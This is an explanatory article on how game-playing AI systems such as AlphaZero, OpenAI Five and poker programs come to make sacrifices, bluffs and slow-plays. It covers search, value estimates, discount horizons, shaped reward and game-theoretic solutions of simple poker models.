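# Sacrifice, bluffing and delayed payoff in game-playing AI systems

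## The systems and the terms

Game-playing AI systems are programs that choose moves in board games, card games and video games. Since 2016 the strongest have learned mostly through practice, while older programs relied on knowledge that human experts wrote in by hand. Many of their moves have names familiar to human players. In chess they sacrifice pieces. In poker they bet heavily with worthless hands and sometimes bet nothing with excellent ones. In Stratego, a board game in which each player conceals the ranks of 40 pieces, they advance weak pieces as if they were strong. In Diplomacy, a game of negotiation among seven powers, a program may keep an alliance for many turns before breaking it.

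Sacrifices and bluffs give something up now for a later gain that may never come, and people readily take them as signs of patience or cunning. Whether that interpretation is right depends on what counts as giving something up and on how the program chooses the move.

### How a program chooses a move

A chess position from 1858 helps define the terms. The American master Paul Morphy was playing White against two amateurs in Paris. After fifteen moves, each side had a queen, a rook and a bishop; White also had seven pawns, while Black had five pawns and a knight. Morphy moved his queen to b8, where the knight could take it. Taking it was Black's only legal reply, and Morphy's rook then gave checkmate on d8 (16.Qb8+ Nxb8 17.Rd8#). He could instead have exchanged queens with 16.Qxe6+ fxe6 and played on with two extra pawns against the knight.

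A modern program uses two learned quantities in a position like this. Its *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives each available move a probability. Its *value estimate* is its prediction of the final result from the present position. In AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, one network produces both. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) writes this as (p, v) = f_θ(s), where s is the position, θ is the network's adjustable parameters, p lists a probability for every move, and v runs from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Suppose such a network gives the queen exchange 60% and the queen sacrifice 3% in Morphy's position, and puts v at −0.2 for White. (These figures, like the other estimates for this position below, are invented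 for illustration.) A program that chose its move using only this policy would most likely exchange queens.

*Search* means exploring possible continuations when choosing a move, outside the network's single pass. AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which runs many short simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position and steps through a tree of continuations, favouring moves with few visits, a high policy probability and a high average value. The network evaluates the position where the simulation stops, and the program uses the result to update the average values of the moves that led there. The policy keeps the tree narrow, and AlphaZero examined about 80 thousand chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, the leading conventional engine of the time.

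In Morphy's position, the 3% delays the queen sacrifice but does not rule it out. Once a simulation gets past the only legal reply and reaches the rook's mate, its value is +1 by the rules of chess, so no estimate is needed. The average for the sacrifice rises, more of the later simulations follow it, and the program plays it because it has the most visits.

A network's policy and value estimate can disagree about sacrifices. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied Leela Chess Zero, an engine trained in the style of AlphaZero. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer of the network picked the winning move but the final policy preferred another. Of these, 87.3% involved a sacrifice. Yet in 97.0% of such cases, the same network's value output rated the position after the winning move above the position after the preferred one.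 The network may therefore underrate sacrifices in its policy but not in its value estimate, so descriptions of how a program plays should include whether search was running.

The numbers in the network come from *self-play*, training in which the agent's opponents are copies or earlier versions of itself. AlphaZero began with random parameters and the rules of the game, and chose the moves for both sides by search. Every finished game then corrected the network in two ways. The final result z (+1, 0 or −1) corrected the value estimates along the way, and the share of search visits that each move had received, written π, corrected the policy. In one formula, training reduces the loss

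l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term grows as the prediction v departs from the actual result. The second grows when the policy gives little probability to moves that the search favoured, and the third, weighted by c, penalises large parameters. None of the terms includes a count of pieces. If search finds 16.Qb8+ in a training game, the updated policy will give that move more than 3%, and the next search in a similar position will start closer to the answer. Over 700,000 training steps of 4,096 positions each, the network can learn to propose moves without search that it first found by searching.

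An *episode* is the stretch of play over which training adds up reward, usually one game or one poker hand. Morphy's whole game would be one episode, ending with the mate on move 17. Episodes differ greatly in length. A poker hand ends after a few decisions, but a Stratego player often needs hundreds of moves to win, according to *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022).

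### Three measures of cost

Whether Morphy's queen move loses anything depends on the measure. Chess players usually count *material*, with a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. By this measure, White has 24 points before the sacrifice and Black has 25. After the knight takes the queen, White has 15 and Black still has 25.

| Position | Material, White minus Black | Value estimate for White | Reward received by White |
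|---|---|---|---|
| Before White's 16th move | −1 | −0.2 | 0 |
| After the queen exchange | −1 | −0.2 | 0 |
| After the queen sacrifice and its capture | −10 | +1 | 0 |
| After checkmate | −10 | game over | +1 |

Piece values derived from AlphaZero's games are close to those on the human scale. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), researchers fitted piece values to positions and results from AlphaZero's self-play games and obtained 3.05 pawns for a knight, 3.33 for a bishop, 5.63 for a rook and 9.5 for a queen. By those figures Morphy goes from 1.05 pawns behind to 10.55 behind, nearly the same as on the human scale. The researchers caution that their values are not definitive, since AlphaZero's games do not cover the variety of human play. The values are also averages over many games, so there can still be individual positions in which losing the queen helps a player more than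 keeping it.

The *agent's own estimate of winning* is a different quantity, and the sacrifice raises it from −0.2 to +1. The rise reflects an error in the first estimate. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) explains that in a game without chance or hidden information, the true value of a position equals the value of the position after the best move. Morphy's position was therefore worth +1 before he sacrificed the queen. For a perfect evaluator, the sacrifice keeps that value, the exchange may lose it, and no move can raise it. A sacrifice is therefore a gain compared with the alternatives, or with what an imperfect network predicted before searching, and the program does not accept a loss in either comparison.

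Material and the engine's estimate of a position are easier to confuse in older engines. The Stockfish version that AlphaZero faced in 2017 scored a position by adding up weighted handcrafted features, including the point values of the pieces. Giving up a queen lowered that score directly until search found the compensation. AlphaZero's value estimate has no built-in penalty for losing a queen, and anything it has learned about queens comes from the results of games.

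The remaining measure is the *reward that training uses*. Plaat notes that for games such as chess, programmers commonly set it at +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, with 0 at every position before the end. Losing the queen therefore brings a reward of 0, as does exchanging it or moving a pawn, and the +1 comes with checkmate. A discount factor can shrink the reward for each step of delay, but Plaat sets it to 1 in these games, so delay does not reduce the reward.

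This neutrality comes from how programmers set up board games, and some other systems lack it. Some train with *shaped reward*, which adds reward for intermediate events to the reward for winning. OpenAI Five, which plays the team video game Dota 2, received some for destroying enemy towers. Such a system may have to forgo reward now to win later, so a sacrifice can be a loss of the same reward that training optimises. In poker, the reward is the money won or lost on a hand, so chips are both what people use to measure a sacrifice and what the program is rewarded in, although the program receives nothing until the hand is over.

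### Sacrifices, bluffs and slow-plays

Morphy's move is a *tactical sacrifice*, which wins back the material or leads to mate within a few forced moves. Some chess writers call this a sham sacrifice because the player gives nothing up for long. A *positional sacrifice* gives up material for lasting advantages, such as freer pieces or an exposed enemy king, with no forced sequence that wins it back. Mikhail Tal, playing Black against Boris Spassky in Moscow in 1971, gave up a pawn on move 14. In return he got open lines for his pieces, a secure central square for a knight and a weak white pawn to attack. The game ended in a draw.

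Positional sacrifices are better evidence of learning than tactical ones. Search can follow a tactical sacrifice to its end and check it against the rules, so a program with a mediocre network and plenty of computing time will find many of them. With a positional sacrifice, the search stops long before the result is known, and the choice depends on value estimates of positions in which one side has less material and the game is still open. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) report in *AlphaZero* that the program gives up material early for gains that come only in the long term. Such play has to rely mainly on the trained network.

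A *bluff* is an action taken with a weak hand or piece that the player would also take with a strong one, so that the opponent cannot tell which it is. For example, a poker player who has missed every draw by the last round of betting may bet the size of the pot, as they would with the best possible hand. The player wins the pot if the opponent folds and loses the bet if the opponent calls. The bluff works only because the player also bets this way with strong hands. An opponent who knew the player never did so would call every time. In Stratego, a player can bluff by moving a low-ranked piece toward a strong enemy piece, as they might with a piece strong enough to capture it. Chess has no bluffs in this sense because both players see the whole board.

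Hidden information therefore changes what it means to choose well. In chess, a player can simply pick the move that leads to the position of highest value. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) stress in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that when cards or pieces are concealed, the value of a decision also depends on what the player would have done with other holdings, because the opponent has to reason about those possibilities. The number of possible holdings varies enormously, from 1,326 hands in Texas hold'em, the standard form of poker, to more than 10³³ arrangements of the pieces in Stratego.

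*Slow-playing*, the reverse of bluffing, means playing a strong hand weakly on an early betting round to win more on a later one. A player with three aces might check (bet nothing) so that an opponent with a middling hand stays in and puts money into the pot later. Checking gives up an immediate bet and may give the opponent a free card that beats the aces. A slow-play needs a later round to work, whereas a bluff on the last round succeeds or fails with the opponent's next action. Slow-playing therefore resembles a positional sacrifice more closely than bluffing does. Equilibrium theory addresses how often a sound player should do either.

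### The systems and the levels they reached

Most of the evidence comes from nine systems. DeepMind built AlphaGo, AlphaZero, AlphaStar and DeepNash, OpenAI built OpenAI Five, and Meta built Cicero. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm at Carnegie Mellon University built Libratus and Pluribus, and a small university group built Ataraxos. The years below are those of each system's main result. "Search" means search during play, after training has finished.

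| System | Game | Year | Search | Human data | One episode | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Go | 2016 | Yes | Yes | One game | Beat the top professional Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| AlphaZero | Chess, shogi, Go | 2017 | Yes | No | One game | Superhuman |
| Libratus | Two-player no-limit hold'em | 2017 | Yes | No | One hand | Superhuman |
| Pluribus | Six-player no-limit hold'em | 2019 | Yes | No | One hand | Superhuman |
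| AlphaStar | StarCraft II | 2019 | No | Yes | One match | Grandmaster, the top league of human players |
| OpenAI Five | Dota 2 | 2019 | No | No | One match | Beat the reigning world champions under restricted rules |
| DeepNash | Stratego | 2022 | No | No | One game | Human expert |
| Cicero | Diplomacy | 2022 | Yes, a planning step each turn | Yes | One game | Among the better human players in an online league |
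| Ataraxos | Stratego | 2025 | Yes | No | One game | Superhuman |

The column on human data matters for any claim that a program discovered its sacrifices or bluffs. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) reports that AlphaGo learned partly from the moves of human experts, while its successor AlphaGo Zero did not use them. A surprising move by AlphaGo could therefore, in principle, come partly from human play. AlphaZero trained without human games, so it cannot have learned its sacrifices by imitating them.

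"Superhuman" fits only some of these systems, and claims to the term rest on different kinds of test. Brown and Sandholm used the word in the titles of their papers on Libratus and Pluribus, which played professionals. Silver and colleagues claimed it for AlphaZero based on matches against other programs, which is reasonable in chess because engines had been stronger than any human for years. AlphaStar's league placed it among the best human players, but not above all of them. Cicero finished among the better human players, which is a considerable result in a game that depends on persuading six other people, but does not justify calling it superhuman.

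The distinction between expert and superhuman play can matter a great deal in Stratego. Perolat and colleagues claim only that DeepNash reached human expert level. It won 42 of 50 ranked games on the Gravon website and placed third in the site's rankings. The best human players stayed ahead of programs until Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history, with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws. Sokota and colleagues call this the first superhuman result in Stratego. A bluff by DeepNash is therefore evidence of how an expert-level program plays, and a stronger player might consider it a mistake.

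## How training sets the length of time an agent takes into account

Training can teach a program to give something up now only if the later gain counts in the quantity that training maximises. That quantity is the *return*, the sum of rewards from the present step to the end of the episode, weighted by how soon they arrive:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the next step, r₂ the reward for the step after it, and γ the *discount factor*, a number no greater than 1. When γ is below 1, each further step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ, so the weight shrinks exponentially with delay. The sum stops at the end of the episode, which is the end of the game.

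### Horizon and half-life

A value of γ means little until one knows how long a step lasts. In chess a step is a move, and a game usually has about 80. OpenAI Five chose an action on every fourth frame of a game that runs at 30 frames a second, so its steps lasted 0.133 seconds and a 45-minute game of Dota 2 had about 20,000 of them. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, convert γ into game time with the formula

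H = T / (1 − γ),

where T is the game time per step and H is the *horizon*. The formula comes from adding up the weights, since 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). An endless steady stream of reward is worth as much, after discounting, as 1/(1 − γ) steps of it at full weight.

With γ = 0.9993, the horizon is 0.133/0.0007 = 190 seconds, or about three minutes. (Berner and colleagues give 180 seconds because 0.9993 is a rounded figure.) Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, report γ = 1 − 1/6300, which gives 6,300 × 0.133 = 840 seconds, or 14 minutes. The two values of γ differ by less than 0.0006, but the difference compounds with each step. Ten minutes of play is about 4,500 steps, so a reward ten minutes away keeps about 4% of its weight with the three-minute horizon (0.9993⁴⁵⁰⁰) and about 49% with the 14-minute one ((1 − 1/6300)⁴⁵⁰⁰).

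| Where OpenAI used it | γ | Horizon | Half-life | Weight of a reward 1 minute away | Weight of a reward 10 minutes away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five, lowest setting | 0.9978 | 1 min | 0.7 min | 37% | under 0.01% |
| Starting agent in the horizon experiment | 0.9993 | 3 min | 2 min | 73% | 4% |
| Rerun, a second agent, highest setting | 0.9996 | 6 min | 4 min | 85% | 19% |
| OpenAI Five, highest setting | 0.9998 | 14 min | 10 min | 93% | 49% |
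| Test run with reward for the result only | 0.99996 | 60 min | 42 min | 98% | 85% |

A reward exactly one horizon away still has about 37% of its weight, and rewards beyond the horizon count for less and less. The *half-life*, the delay at which a reward has lost half its weight, is about 0.69 times the horizon. OpenAI's early figures for its Dota agents were half-lives, whereas Berner and colleagues give horizons, so comparing them requires a conversion. For example, a half-life of five minutes is a horizon of a little over seven minutes.

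### How a late reward changes an early action

A long horizon gives late rewards weight, but the training algorithm must still estimate which of the many earlier actions contributed to them. Researchers call this problem *credit assignment*.

The most direct solution, which AlphaZero uses for its value estimate, is to make the return that actually followed, called a *Monte Carlo return*, the target for every position in the game. If White gives up a pawn on move 14 and wins on move 70, the position after the sacrifice gets the target +1, just like the position before mate. The delay does not weaken the signal, but the signal is noisy. If White had blundered on move 60 and lost, the same sound sacrifice would have received −1. Such accidents average out only over many games.

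*Bootstrapping* uses the agent's own value estimate in place of the result of the rest of the game. After one step, the target for the earlier position is r + γV(s′), where r is the reward just received and V(s′) is the estimate for the new position. Suppose the network values a position at −0.2, the agent moves, and the network values the new position at +0.1. With no reward in between and γ = 1, the target for the earlier position becomes +0.1, and training makes that move more likely. The agent can learn this way before the game is over, and a blunder later in the game doesn't affect this update, but any error in the value estimate passes into the target.

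A *λ-return* mixes the two methods. Let G⁽ⁿ⁾ be a target that uses n steps of actual reward and the value estimate from there on. The λ-return is

G^λ = (1 − λ)(G⁽¹⁾ + λG⁽²⁾ + λ²G⁽³⁾ + …).

Setting λ to 0 gives one-step bootstrapping, and setting it to 1 gives the Monte Carlo return. OpenAI Five used an estimator of this family with λ = 0.95. At that setting, the estimator uses rewards from 1/(1 − λ) = 20 steps on average, or 2.7 seconds of Dota, before relying on the value estimate.

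Which method works better depends on the decision. Sokota and colleagues report that Ataraxos learns its moves from λ-returns but learns how to arrange its 40 pieces before the game from Monte Carlo returns. They remark that the advantage of Monte Carlo returns for arranging the pieces is unusual in reinforcement learning.

Bootstrapping also makes an accurate value estimate very important. During training, AlphaStar's value estimate used information from the opponent's side of the game, which the policy did not receive. In a test against fixed opponents, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues found an average win rate of 82% with that information and 22% without it (*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*).

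### Hour-long games from two-second windows

Raiman and colleagues point out that OpenAI Five learned to play hour-long games while back-propagating through only 16 steps, or 2.1 seconds. *Back-propagation* works backwards through a network's operations to find how much each parameter contributed to an error. OpenAI Five's network updated its memory at every step, so the calculation could in principle have run back through the whole game, but OpenAI stopped it after 16 steps.

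Because of that limit, an error at minute 25 cannot directly correct what the network stored in memory at minute 5. Rewards beyond that limit can still affect an action, because the value estimate carries information about them separately.

OpenAI's machines sent games to training in segments of 256 steps, about 34 seconds each. Suppose a team wins at minute 40. The last segment contains the win, so training raises the value estimates for positions in that segment. When a segment in a later game ends in a similar position, its targets use the value estimate for that position in place of the unknown rest of the game, so they rise too. Actions that lead towards such positions become more likely. Over many games, this carries information about winning back to minute 39, then to minute 38, and eventually to the opening.

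An hour-long game has more than 100 segments, so information about a reward at the end must be passed back many times to reach the beginning. OpenAI Five's training gave plenty of opportunity for this, with about seven million parameter updates by early April 2019 (220,000 iterations of 32 updates). The network also applies what it learns in one position to similar ones, so it does not have to repeat the whole process for each game.

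Before OpenAI used short segments, its machines collected entire games before sending them to training. Some games took up to two hours to play, and by the time the data arrived, the network had gone through thousands of updates. Berner and colleagues say the corrections computed from such old data were often useless or destructive. Short segments kept the data fresh, and bootstrapping let the network learn from segments that didn't include the game's result.

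A separate predictor of the winner provides fairly clean evidence that information travels between segments. Berner and colleagues attached it to the network's memory and trained it with the actual result only in the last segment of a game. In every other segment, they used the predictor's own estimate at the segment's end as the label. They applied no discounting. The predictor still became reasonably accurate, and even an early, weak version of the agent could tell to some extent which situations led to a win.

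### The horizon experiment

A longer horizon may not improve play, because credit could become too faint or too noisy to use over long delays. Berner and colleagues tested the effect of the horizon by taking a skilled agent trained at 180 seconds and resuming its training with several different horizons. One copy continued at 180 seconds as a baseline, so that the extra training alone could not explain a gain. They measured each copy's win rate against the agent as it was when training resumed. They chose a skilled agent because they expected long-term planning to appear only in strong play.

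Longer horizons gave higher win rates, up to the longest tried (6 to 12 minutes), though the gains shrank as the horizon grew. Berner and colleagues conclude that their method could assign credit accurately over long periods and learn actions that maximise rewards 6 to 12 minutes ahead.

The experiment supports the claim that a three-minute horizon was too short. The claim about rewards 12 minutes ahead is harder to establish this way, because lengthening the horizon raises the weight of every delayed reward. Going from 3 minutes to 12 raises the weight of a reward five minutes away from about a fifth to about two thirds, so some or all of the improvement could come from rewards at that distance.

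Results from Rerun, the second agent in the table above, also suggest that most of the benefit of extending the horizon comes before it reaches the longest values. OpenAI trained Rerun from scratch in the final version of the game environment and raised its horizon from 180 to 360 seconds. It won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five, whose horizon had risen from 60 to 840 seconds during training. Berner and colleagues infer that the increase from 360 to 840 seconds was not important in the end. But Rerun also avoided ten months of changes to the game and the network, so its win rate does not show that the shorter horizon was better.

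A 14-minute horizon describes how the training target weights future rewards. An agent can respond to those weights by learning habits that tend to help later, without planning 14 minutes ahead. To look for plans, Raiman and colleagues trained small networks to predict events, such as the destruction of a particular tower, from OpenAI Five's memory. They found evidence of plans 30 to 90 seconds before the agent carried them out. However, their predictors discounted future events with a two-minute horizon, so they were poorly suited to finding much longer plans.

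### Reward for the result alone

AlphaZero's reward comes only from the result of the game, and *Diversifying AI* (2023), which extends the program to play chess in more varied ways, gives the discount factor as 1. Every term in the return before the last is zero, so the return from any position is the result of the game.

Such an agent therefore forgoes no reward by waiting. If White can either capture a rook at once or spend three quiet moves bringing a knight towards the enemy king, the capture and the knight moves all earn a reward of 0. The two plans have the same value if they are equally likely to win the game, and the slower plan is better if it wins slightly more often.

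Waiting can still be a mistake, because it gives the opponent time to defend and so lowers the chance of winning. The agent has to learn from games to reflect this in its value estimate. Similarly, a sacrifice can give up a safe draw for a chance of winning at the risk of losing. Silver and colleagues explain that AlphaZero maximises the expected result and takes draws into account, unlike AlphaGo Zero, which assumed that every game ended in a win or a loss. An even chance of winning or losing has an expected result of 0, the same as a certain draw, so AlphaZero's reward favours neither.

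*Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (2019) notes that a program rewarded only for the result of a game has no explicit incentive to win in fewer moves at chess or shogi, or by more points at Go. A long win may look like deliberate patience, but the training gave the program no reason to finish sooner. The paper proposes training on a ranking of outcomes instead, in which the designer can place quicker or larger wins above others.

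AlphaStar fits this account with some qualifications. Vinyals and colleagues designed its reinforcement learning to maximise the win rate, which does not depend on how long the wins take. But some agents in training also received a reward for following a strategy taken from human games, such as a particular order of buildings. Such an agent could lose reward by delaying a building, even if the delay helped it win. Training also penalised all agents for departing from the action probabilities of a network trained on human play. In the online matches against people, AlphaStar played without a prescribed strategy.

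### Reward along the way

Reward for the result alone is neutral about time, but a weak agent in a long game may almost never win, which leaves it very little to learn from. Researchers add other rewards for this reason, though these don't guarantee success. In *StarCraft II* (2017), which introduced the game as a research environment, the baseline agents could not beat the easiest built-in opponent, whether the reward was the result or the game's running score.

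*On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft* (2018) found problems with rewarding either the result or the running score. Rewarding the result worked well against easy opponents but relatively poorly against a harder one. When the reward was the running score, an agent could keep improving its score and miss the best moment to attack the enemy base. These early agents were far weaker than AlphaStar, but they show how reward for intermediate success can conflict with the goal of winning.

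OpenAI chose shaped reward for Dota 2 and set the weights using its team members' knowledge of the game. A win gave every hero on the team 5 points. Destroying a tower gave each hero between 2.25 and 4.5 points, and destroying a barracks gave 6. A hero lost 1 point for dying and gained 0.006 for each unit of gold. OpenAI also subtracted the opposing team's average reward from each hero's, so that one side's gain was the other's loss. Because heroes grow stronger and collect much more late in a game, OpenAI multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes played. At minute 40, a barracks was worth about 0.8 points, while a win was still worth 5.

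One form of shaping provably leaves the best policy unchanged. It gives each position s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the reward γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) when the agent moves from s to s′. The agent loses reward when the potential falls and regains it when the potential recovers, and over a whole game the additions cancel except for a fixed amount. Berner and colleagues say that they modelled their reward loosely on this form and that its guarantees do not apply. For example, a hero kept the reward for gold even after spending or losing the gold. OpenAI Five's training could therefore in principle favour some actions that did not help it win.

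In a simplified case, the horizon alone determines whether training encourages a sacrifice. Suppose that at minute 10 a hero can hold off the enemy and die, which will let the team destroy a second-tier tower at minute 15. Ignore all other rewards, and assume that heroes do not share individual rewards. The adjustment for game time reduces the penalty for the death from 1 point to 0.6 and the reward for the tower from 3 points to 1.39. With a shorter horizon (γ = 0.9993), discounting over the five-minute delay reduces the tower's reward further, to 0.29, so the sacrifice loses 0.31 points overall. With a longer horizon (γ = 1 − 1/6300), the tower's reward falls only to 0.98, and the sacrifice gains 0.38 points.

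Berner and colleagues also trained a small agent with reward for the result alone and a one-hour horizon. It learned much more slowly than the agent with shaped reward, but to their surprise it eventually beat a hand-written program consistently. It reached 155 on OpenAI's skill scale, compared with about 100 for the hand-written program and 254 for the version that beat the world champions. The small agent played less effectively early in the game but had learned to coordinate fights towards the end of the game. One would expect this pattern if credit spreads backwards from the result, though a single small run cannot establish the cause. Shaped reward was therefore not necessary for learning Dota to a modest level, but it remains unknown whether an agent could reach champion level without it.

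### Why discounting favours quick wins

Even with no intermediate rewards, a discount factor γ below 1 makes an agent prefer the quicker of two equally certain wins, because a win n steps away is worth γⁿ. The agent may even prefer a quick, uncertain win to a slow, certain one. For example, a Dota team might be able to attack now and win with probability p, or wait ten minutes and win for sure. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, the attack is worth 2p − 1, and the agent prefers it when this exceeds γⁿ, where n is the number of steps in ten minutes.

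With γ = 1, waiting is worth 1, and the team should wait unless the attack is certain to succeed. With the 14-minute horizon, waiting is worth 0.49, and attacking is better whenever p exceeds about 75%. With the three-minute horizon, waiting is worth only 0.04, and a 53% chance of success is enough to justify attacking. Discounting encourages a losing team to delay. With the 14-minute horizon, a loss ten minutes away counts as −0.49 instead of −1, so putting it off improves the return even if the team still loses.

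An interpretation of discounting in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) helps explain this behaviour. Discounting by γ makes an agent value rewards exactly as it would if it did not discount but the episode had a probability 1 − γ of ending at every step. For γ = 0.9993, that is a 0.07% risk every 0.133 seconds, which leaves only a 4% chance that the game lasts another ten minutes. Hurrying is sensible in such a game. Dota 2 itself has no such risk, so the hurry comes from the designers' choice of γ. Designers use discounting in practice because it helps keep learning stable.

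People discount delayed rewards differently from an agent with a constant γ. Fedus and colleagues give the example of someone who takes $1 million today over $1.1 million tomorrow, yet chooses $1.1 million in 366 days over $1 million in 365. When day 365 arrives, that person may well want to switch. People and many animals discount rewards roughly in proportion to 1/(1 + kt), for a delay t and some positive k, which produces such reversals. With a constant γ, each extra day of delay reduces a reward by the same proportion, so the order of two dated rewards never changes as they come closer. If training at a given γ favours giving up a tower at minute 15 for a larger gain at minute 20, it does so whether the trade is judged at minute 5 or at minute 14, unless something in the game has changed between the two.

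## Why optimal play with hidden cards includes bluffs and slow-plays

Poker hands are short, so the length of an agent's horizon has little effect on how it bets. An agent that only tries to win as much money as possible will still sometimes bet with a hand that is sure to lose if called. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted to formalise such play in the 1920s, and Stanford University's *Von Neumann and the Development of Game* describes poker as his inspiration for game theory.

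### A bluff on the last round

Suppose the pot holds 100 and one player, the bettor, has a last chance to bet. The bettor is equally likely to hold an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, and only the bettor knows which. If the bettor checks, the stronger hand wins the pot. If the bettor bets 100, the opponent can fold and give up the pot, or call by putting in another 100. The 100 already in the pot belongs to neither player, so winning it counts as a gain.

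The bettor should always bet the unbeatable hand, because a bet wins at least as much as a check. The bettor then only has to decide how often to bet the worthless hand.

| Bets with a worthless hand | Average winnings if the opponent always folds | Average winnings if the opponent always calls | Guaranteed average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Half the time | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Always | 100 | 50 | 50 |

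If the bettor never bluffs, the opponent folds to every bet, and the bettor wins the pot only in the half of hands where it is strong, for an average of 50. If the bettor always bluffs, the opponent always calls, and the bettor again averages 50. Bluffing with half the worthless hands raises the average to 75, whether the opponent calls or folds. One third of the bets are then bluffs, so the opponent breaks even by calling, since a call risks 100 to win 200.

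The opponent should call half the time. A bluff then wins 100 as often as it loses 100, so on average it earns nothing, the same as checking the worthless hand. The bettor gains only from its strong hands, which earn 150 on average (100 when the opponent folds and 200 when it calls) instead of 100. If the opponent kept calling half the time, the bettor could stop bluffing without earning any less. But an opponent that noticed would stop calling, and the strong hands would earn less.

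Ferguson and Ferguson, in *The Endgame in Poker*, solve this situation for any pot K, bet b and probability P of a strong hand. The bettor should bluff with a worthless hand with probability

b/(K + b) × P/(1 − P),

and the opponent should call with probability K/(K + b). With a bet of 50 in the example, the bettor bluffs with a third of its worthless hands, and the opponent calls two thirds of the time. If strong hands are common enough (two thirds or more with a bet of 100), the bettor should bet everything and the opponent should always fold. The right amount of bluffing therefore follows from the cards and the stakes.

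Ferguson and Ferguson also solve the game with a second betting round. Suppose the bettor has a strong hand one third of the time and can bet 100 in the first round and 300 in the second, each equal to the pot at that point. The bettor should bet with five eighths of its worthless hands in the first round and, if the opponent calls, bet again with two fifths of those. This strategy wins an average of 75 from the pot, compared with 50 when there is only one round. So a program that bets a worthless hand in one round and gives up in the next may be playing optimally.

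### Which hands should bluff

Many real poker hands fall between unbeatable and worthless. In von Neumann's model of poker, each player puts 1 into the pot and receives a random number from 0 to 1 as a hand. The first player can check, which leads to a comparison of hands, or bet a fixed amount. Ferguson and Ferguson's *On the Borel and von Neumann Poker Models* gives the solution for a bet of 2, the size of the pot. The first player bets with hands above 7/9 or below 1/9 and checks with the rest, while the second player calls with hands above 5/9. Bluffs again make up a third of the bets.

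An optimal player bluffs with the very worst hands because they rarely win after a check, so betting them gives up the least. If the opponent calls the bluff, a hand of 0.5 will almost certainly lose, just like a hand of 0.05, but the 0.5 hand would often have won after a check.

Von Neumann's bettor always bets with certain hands and always checks with the rest, so the unpredictability comes from the cards, not from randomised choices. Norman's *Bluffing as a mixed strategy* shows that this solution fails when the first player may choose among many bet sizes. In Norman's modified solution, the first player bluffs at random with weak hands.

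### Checking a strong hand

Now give the opponent the chance to bet 100 after a check, and suppose the bettor holds the unbeatable hand. Betting earns 150 on average if the opponent calls half the time. Checking earns 100 if the opponent checks too, and 200 if the opponent bets, because the bettor then calls. If q is the chance that the opponent bets, checking earns

100(1 − q) + 200q = 100 + 100q.

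Checking a strong hand is better than betting it when q is above one half. If the bettor never checked strong hands, a check would reveal weakness. The opponent would then bet more often, q would rise, and checking a strong hand would win more. If the bettor checked every strong hand, the opponent would grow cautious after a check, and betting would win more. Optimal play is therefore to check strong hands some of the time and bet them the rest.

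This illustration is not a full solution of the game. It holds the opponent's calling rate at one half, although that rate would also change if the bettor checked some strong hands. It also assumes that the opponent has a reason to bet after a check. In the first example the opponent has no reason to bet, because its hand already beats every worthless hand. To have one, it needs a mixture of possible hands, some of which can profit by making a better hand fold or a worse one call. If the opponent would bet only on a later round, the bettor must also account for the risk that a new card will beat the bettor's hand.

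In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, Kuhn solved a complete game that contains both bluffs and slow-plays. Two players each put in one unit and draw one card from a pack of three, numbered 1 to 3. The first player bets one unit or passes. If the first player passes and the second bets, the first can still call. Betting with a 1 is a bluff, and passing with a 3 is a slow-play, which Kuhn calls underbidding.

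The second player has a single optimal strategy. It always bets or calls with a 3, bluffs with a 1 one third of the time after a pass, and calls a bet with a 2 one third of the time. The first player has infinitely many optimal strategies. It can bet its 3 with any probability γ, as long as it bluffs with a 1 with probability γ/3 and calls with a 2, after passing, with probability (γ + 1)/3. For example, if it slow-plays half its 3s, it should bluff with one sixth of its 1s. Against the second player's optimal strategy, a 3 earns the first player 7/6 units on average whether it bets or passes.

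Slow-playing is therefore optional for the first player in this game, but small changes to the stakes alter that. Kuhn found that if the bet is smaller than the ante, the first player should never slow-play. If the bet is between one and two times the ante, the first player should always slow-play its 3 and never bluff, while the second player still bluffs. If the bet is exactly twice the ante, both players can play optimally without bluffing. Hidden cards make bluffs and slow-plays possible, but whether optimal play uses them depends on the rules.

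### What an equilibrium guarantees

In a *Nash equilibrium*, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In the first example, the strategies form an equilibrium when one player bluffs with half the worthless hands and the other calls half the time. That game is also *zero-sum*, meaning that whatever one player wins the other loses, if each player's share of the original pot counts as their own stake.

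In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum average result against any opponent, because the opponent cannot gain by deviating from equilibrium and the player loses only what the opponent gains. Von Neumann proved in his 1928 minimax theorem that the best average result one player can guarantee is also the lowest the other player can hold them to. This result is called the *value* of the game. In Kuhn's poker, the value is a loss of 1/18 of a unit per hand for the first player and an equal gain for the second, so a program that plays an equilibrium strategy in both seats equally often will not lose on average.

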